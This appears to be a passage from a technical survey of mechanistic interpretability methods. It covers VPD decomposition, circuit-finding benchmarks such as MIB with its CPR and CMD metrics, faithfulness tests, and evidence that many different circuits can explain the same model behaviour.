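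| Method | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each MLP block does. VPD's results are more consistent because each reduced model uses part of the original weights and keeps the original non-linear functions.

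VPD also works on attention. None of its query or key subcomponents in the second layer was confined to one head, and one query-key pair that attends to recent tokens had substantial weight in several heads. This suggests that some attention behaviour is spread across heads, so a method that scores whole heads would split that behaviour between them.

### Circuits for a pronoun and a bracket

To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and search for the smallest set that reproduces the prediction. They then use slopes to draw edges between these subcomponents, blocking the gradient through other subcomponents. The edges therefore still depend on the assumption of local linearity.

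For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table compares the circuits they found with and without adversarial masks.

| Circuit | Subcomponents | Predicted importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found with adversarial and random masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Found with importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

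A circuit found with random masks alone had 14 subcomponents, and its probability under adversarial masks was also below 0.0005.

The six subcomponents form two pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Both pathways also appear in the larger circuit. The small circuit makes "her" more likely than the full model does because it leaves out the parts that support other words. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but that they don't explain how the full model reaches it.

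They ran the same search on "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". Of the 150 subcomponents in the "princess" circuit, 95 reappeared at the same positions. The small circuit for "his" also predicted "his" on the "princess" sentence, which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect circuits found with learned masks, such as those from Edge Pruning, to have the same weakness. They didn't test those circuits, and Edge Pruning patches edges instead of removing weights, so the size of the problem may differ.

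The other case is the prompt "< u , v", where the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The circuit has 158 subcomponents. Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". There, this information helps form a query for an opening bracket in the third layer, so the attention layers work partly in series.

Removing one late MLP subcomponent from the full model lowers the probability to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops sum to 0.693, which is more than the joint drop of 0.501. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22, so the effects are almost additive. Whether these two subcomponents seem to interact therefore depends on how we measure the output.

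### Limits of the method

VPD uses a predictor, itself a neural network, to identify which subcomponents matter on an input. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the predictor has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model being studied. Nobody has interpreted the predictor, so VPD can show which subcomponents matter but not why.

The important subcomponents can still interact in complicated ways inside the MLP blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated these interactions from how often two subcomponents are active together and how much they affect the same neurons. In the first layer, most of the strong estimated interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with many others. They call this estimate crude, and it doesn't measure how much the interactions affect the output.

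Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether they could edit the model by hand. They changed the write direction of one subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them with "o", as in a surprised face. They chose this task partly because a few subcomponents seemed to handle it almost exclusively. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

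The largest model in these experiments is about 1/200 the size of the 13-billion-parameter model in which Edge Pruning found circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to need a larger importance predictor for larger models and more steps of adversarial search during training for deeper ones. They suggest that decomposing a model on only a subset of its data could reduce the computation required.

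## How the methods are compared

Most comparisons so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. More general comparisons use three kinds of test. The first checks whether a method finds a circuit that was deliberately built into a network. The second measures faithfulness on a shared set of tasks and models. The third checks statistically whether a circuit has the properties its discoverers claim.

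### Recovering a known circuit

Researchers can build a circuit into a network by compiling a program into its weights or by training the network to follow one. A method then scores every edge, and researchers usually measure its success by the area under the curve.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, includes a network trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. The version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations did best on this network, with an area of 0.81. Patching each edge separately measures each edge's effect exactly, but it scored only 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. Patching is slow, so it was tested on fewer examples, which may explain part of the low score. *MIB* suggests that interactions between edges may also contribute.

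Which components count as part of the "true" circuit also depends on how one removes the others. Suppose the output is cx, where c is 1 on every input. Patching in the value of c from another input has no effect, because that value is also 1, but setting c to 0 makes the output 0. The component that supplies c is therefore part of the circuit when tested by zeroing but not when tested by patching.

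*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this problem in ACDC's original tests on two compiled transformers. The reference circuits contained the edges needed when everything else was set to zero, but the search algorithms used patching. Two of the three algorithms also removed whole components, although the tests scored them on edges. All three seemed weak on these tests but recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference and the search used the same kind of removal.

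### The MIB benchmark

The circuit track of *MIB* measures faithfulness on four tasks:

- IOI, with 40,000 examples
- arithmetic, with about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with 260 examples whose answers are in the prompt
- ARC, a set of school science questions, with 5,000 easy and 2,500 harder examples

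The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark omits most combinations of model and task where the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 92% on IOI and at most 9% on the other tasks. That leaves 11 combinations, counting the two parts of ARC separately. Each example has a fixed altered version for patching, so that every method uses the same comparison.

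Let m(N) be the logit difference of the intact model, m(∅) the difference with everything patched, and m(C) the difference with everything outside circuit C patched. The faithfulness of C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If Cₖ is the circuit with a share k of the edges, two summary metrics combine the results:

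CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It rewards methods for finding components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. It rewards methods for matching the model, which includes finding components that work against the correct answer.

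A circuit that outperforms the full model does well on CPR and badly on CMD. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the intact model and −1 with everything patched. Method A finds a circuit with half of the edges and a logit difference of 3, so its faithfulness is 4/4 = 1. Method B's circuit of the same size leaves out the negative name movers and has a logit difference of 5, so its faithfulness is 6/4 = 1.5. With only three circuit sizes, the areas are:

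| Share of edges | f for A | f for B | Distance from 1 for A | Distance from 1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | CPR = 0.75 | CPR = 1 | CMD = 0.25 | CMD = 0.5 |

Each area is the average of neighbouring values times the gap between their sizes. B scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. Its CPR equals that of a perfect match at every size, because the excess at 50% offsets the shortfall at smaller sizes.

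Both metrics give little weight to small circuits. With the benchmark's ten sizes, the circuit with half of the edges determines 40% of the score, while the four circuits with 1% or less together determine about 1.4%. ACDC's best-known circuit is in this small range, with 0.2% of the model's edges. In an example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, CPR and CMD both give a better score to a method whose circuits become faithful only at larger sizes and then overshoot than to one that succeeds with small circuits. Their own score therefore spaces sizes logarithmically.

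### The ranking

The table shows CMD for the three combinations on which every method ran, the average over all 11, and the area under the curve for the known circuit. All the methods listed use patching except information flow routes, which selects an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. Uniform gradient sampling learns masks for all edges together.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average CMD | Known circuit |
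|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs interpolated | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, activations interpolated | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

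*MIB* concludes that EAP-IG with interpolated inputs does best on average on both CPR and CMD. Its lead on CMD is small, and EAP did better on the harder science questions, scoring 0.18 against 0.22 (lower is better). Methods that score whole components did worse, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

The two kinds of test also give different results. The information flow routes method matched the winner at finding the known circuit, but its circuits were far less faithful. Learning all the masks together gave no clear advantage, though that method needed too much memory to run on most of the combinations.

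Patching also suits the benchmark better than other kinds of removal, as we would expect, because the benchmark tests every circuit by patching. EAP's average CMD rises from 0.08 to 0.19 when it scores edges by replacing activations with averages instead.

### Later entries

The benchmark became a shared task in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, improved on EAP-IG by starting Edge Pruning from its scores.

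Another, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (2025), found that the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD, so a method's two results can describe different circuits. For a single set of circuits, CPR can differ from 1 by at most CMD. Yet *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), whose own method performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, lists a CMD of 0.00 and a CPR of 1.50 for EAP-IG on IOI in one model. Unless one of these numbers is a misprint, they must come from different circuits.

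Other work from 2026 uses the benchmark to test changes to existing methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps two of the benchmark's best attribution methods and replaces only the gradient calculation. JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka Attribution on CMD in a single untuned run, while Matryoshka Attribution led on CPR, mostly because it overshot.

The ranking may not hold for small circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a task where the model continues a repeated sequence of unrelated words. In four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC kept about 3% to 12% of the edges, and its circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time. EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges were right 2% to 15% of the time. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half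 of the model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that ranking edges separately can select edges that don't connect into a working circuit.

### What replaces the missing parts

The same circuit can look faithful or unfaithful depending on how the rest of the model is replaced. The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score came from replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages. This leaves every edge between the circuit's heads intact, even edges that aren't part of the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that replacing those edges too raised the score to nearly 150%.

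These averages hide large differences between sentences. On some, the circuit recovered more than 10,000% of the logit difference. This can happen when the full model barely prefers one name over the other. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000%. The percentage also depended on which name came first and on how many sentences went into the replacement averages. Replacement averages over only about four sentences reproduced the published 87%, while larger samples gave higher values.

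Another circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, helps identify which of three sports an athlete plays. It works when average activations replace those on the edges left out of the circuit, but its accuracy falls to zero under patching, which replaces them with activations from a prompt about another athlete. Those activations push the model towards the other athlete's sport, whereas averages favour none of the three. The original work was meant to locate where the model recalls the sport, so this result doesn't refute its main claim.

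*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that the way removed activations are replaced is part of the definition of the task. Replacing them with zeros requires an IOI circuit to predict that the next word is a name and to select which name, whereas replacing them with averages over similar sentences requires only the selection. A circuit specified as a set of edges should be tested by removing edges, but there is often no single correct replacement value.

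### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test three properties of an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model each score higher than the other on about half of the examples.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the rest of the network carry no information about the full model's scores.
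- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would.

Nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, so one test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records the change. Repeating this gives a distribution of changes to compare with the change from removing each real edge. The test also corrects for the number of edges tested.

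| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a range of years | fail | fail | fail |

All the tests start by assuming that the circuit has the property, so passing means only that the data gave no strong evidence against it. Shi and colleagues also ran milder tests against random circuits. They conclude that the four circuits from trained models are far from random but could be improved. In two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

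The strict tests don't measure everything their names suggest. The equivalence test doesn't account for the size of a difference, so a circuit that scores 0.001 below the full model on every example fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the examples and 5 below it on the rest passes. The independence test checks only for statistical independence, so a circuit would pass even if the rest of the network got every example right by the same margin, because that constant score would carry no information about the full model's. The minimality test removes edges one at a time, so if a circuit contains both inputs of an OR, each looks unnecessary.

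Bayat Makou and colleagues ran related tests in 2026 on new circuits, not these six. All 75 of their circuits did better than each of 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the remaining six.

### Several explanations of one small network

More than one circuit can pass tests like these. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check every circuit. Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

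Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates consistent with their activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

Starting from algorithms, they tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR they had listed. One is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and the other is (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). They looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, and checked whether swapping in values from another input had the same effect on the network as on the formula. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

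Méloux and colleagues repeated this on networks trained to compute logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when they started from circuits, and fewer than 2% did when they started from algorithms. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

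These counts overstate how different the explanations are. If ten edges don't affect the answer, including or omitting each one gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid circuits. The two formulas are a more serious problem because they describe different intermediate computations in the network, yet both pass the same causal test.

### Circuits that share few edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a similar argument about language models. They run DiscoGP on GPT-2 small to find a circuit that works with all other edges set to zero. They then run it again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. On IOI, this gave two circuits that were both 100% accurate:

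| | Edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Circuit B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance.

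They conclude that the model contains many separate mechanisms for the same task, all of them active in normal operation. The last column of the table casts doubt on this for A and B. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet the remaining network does no better than guessing. If B were a separate mechanism that could do the task by itself, the network should still succeed. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with B.

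Other results in the paper suggest that the circuits depend on shared edges. Across 20 runs with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge across 20 runs. Those 11 edges alone had an accuracy above 90%, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. Removing those three from the other IOI circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. Two circuits can therefore share only a few edges and still both depend on them.

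The three edges run from the input to MLP block 0, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from there to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the correct name. In this circuit its queries and keys receive nothing from the sentence, so it attends equally to every token. If it still lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. This would be a shortcut based on counting names, very different from the mechanism in the known IOI circuit.

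Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is necessary, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. But removing any two reduces it to about 31%, an interaction of about 68 percentage points. This is surprising because the edges form a chain, and removing one already breaks it. Removing a second can only matter through other paths that use the same edges. Chen and colleagues also split the IOI sentences by name order and found accurate circuits for each order that contain none of the three edges.

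They then tested how consistent the circuits from three other methods are on IOI by changing the order in which ACDC tests heads, the names in EAP's sentences and the random seed in Edge Pruning. EAP's circuits overlapped less as they grew, even though the names are irrelevant to the task. The table shows results for the other methods.

| Method | Average edges | Edges in every run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
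| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 99.6% |
| DiscoGP without it | 987 | 20 | 99.95% |
| ACDC, removed edges set to zero | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |
| ACDC, removed edges patched | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |
| Edge Pruning, matching only the answer | 320 | 35 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, matching all predictions | 499 | 226 | 97.0% |

The comparison between methods is rough because the number of edges that appear in every run can only fall as the number of runs increases. Within each method, the criterion makes a large difference. With patching, about half of an average ACDC circuit appears in every run, compared with 14% when removed edges are set to zero. For Edge Pruning, the share falls from 45% to 11% when the circuit has to match only the answer instead of the model's full predictions.

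### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges compute different things. In their task, the model sees five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They divided words into four groups by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

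Circuits from the same condition shared more edges than circuits from different ones, but only slightly. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% within a condition and 36.6% between conditions. This might suggest that the model handles rare and common words with partly different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They started with the edges that all five conditions share and added those found in only one. The additions helped on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
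- In models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three conditions recovered 99% or more of the accuracy that separates this shared core from the full circuit.
- In those same models, they replaced activations from one frequency group with activations from another. The model gave the answer that belonged to the new activations at least 94% of the time.

Only 1% to 2% of the edges unique to one condition appeared in all three runs. Runs on the same kind of words shared as few as 21% of their edges, but the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's test data.

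To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models that used different components for copying and recall. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying. Neither study tested for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

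They also measured how much a common shortcut in testing inflates accuracy. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. For the edges shared by all conditions, the shortcut raised the range of accuracies from 0.12–0.62 to 0.51–0.99. In the largest model, it added 0.85. A circuit can therefore seem faithful because of edges that the search never selected.

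### Redundancy, weak criteria or too fine a grain

Redundancy may explain why searches find different circuits, since a search can keep either of two interchangeable edges. This explanation fits the copying task, where the edges vary from run to run but the circuits remain interchangeable. It fits circuits A and B less well, because removing either one stops the network from solving the task.

For A and B, weak criteria are a better explanation. Their test requires only a choice between two names, and a three-edge shortcut passes it most of the time. Edge Pruning's circuits also become more alike when they have to match all the model's predictions instead of just the answer. The XOR network has a similar problem because, apart from noise, it has only four possible inputs. But even when Edge Pruning's circuits had to match all predictions, more than half of an average circuit was missing from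 at least one other run. ACDC's circuits became less alike when removed edges were set to zero, which is a stricter test than patching.

Comparing circuits edge by edge can also exaggerate how much they differ in what their heads do. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads that attend in the way induction requires belong to the core shared by every condition, although the circuits as a whole overlap by less than 40%. This doesn't justify a coarser faithfulness test, however, because such a test gives circuits credit for edges they don't contain.

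Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Several might be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. This argument is weaker for circuits that only reproduce an answer, because two such circuits may predict different results when someone removes part of the network.

The table shows what each test can miss when components interact.

| Test | What it can miss |
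|---|---|
| Recovering a known circuit | Backups and other interactions that the built network doesn't have |
| CPR, CMD and equivalence | One input of an OR, because the other is enough to reproduce the output |
| Removing the circuit | One input of an AND, because removing the other already breaks the behaviour |
| Independence | A backup that gives the same score on every example |
| Minimality | Redundancy between two edges, because each looks unnecessary while the other remains |
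| Comparing edges between circuits | Different edges that carry the same signal, or a few shared edges that do most of the work |
| Testing a circuit on other inputs | Different mechanisms that give the same answers |
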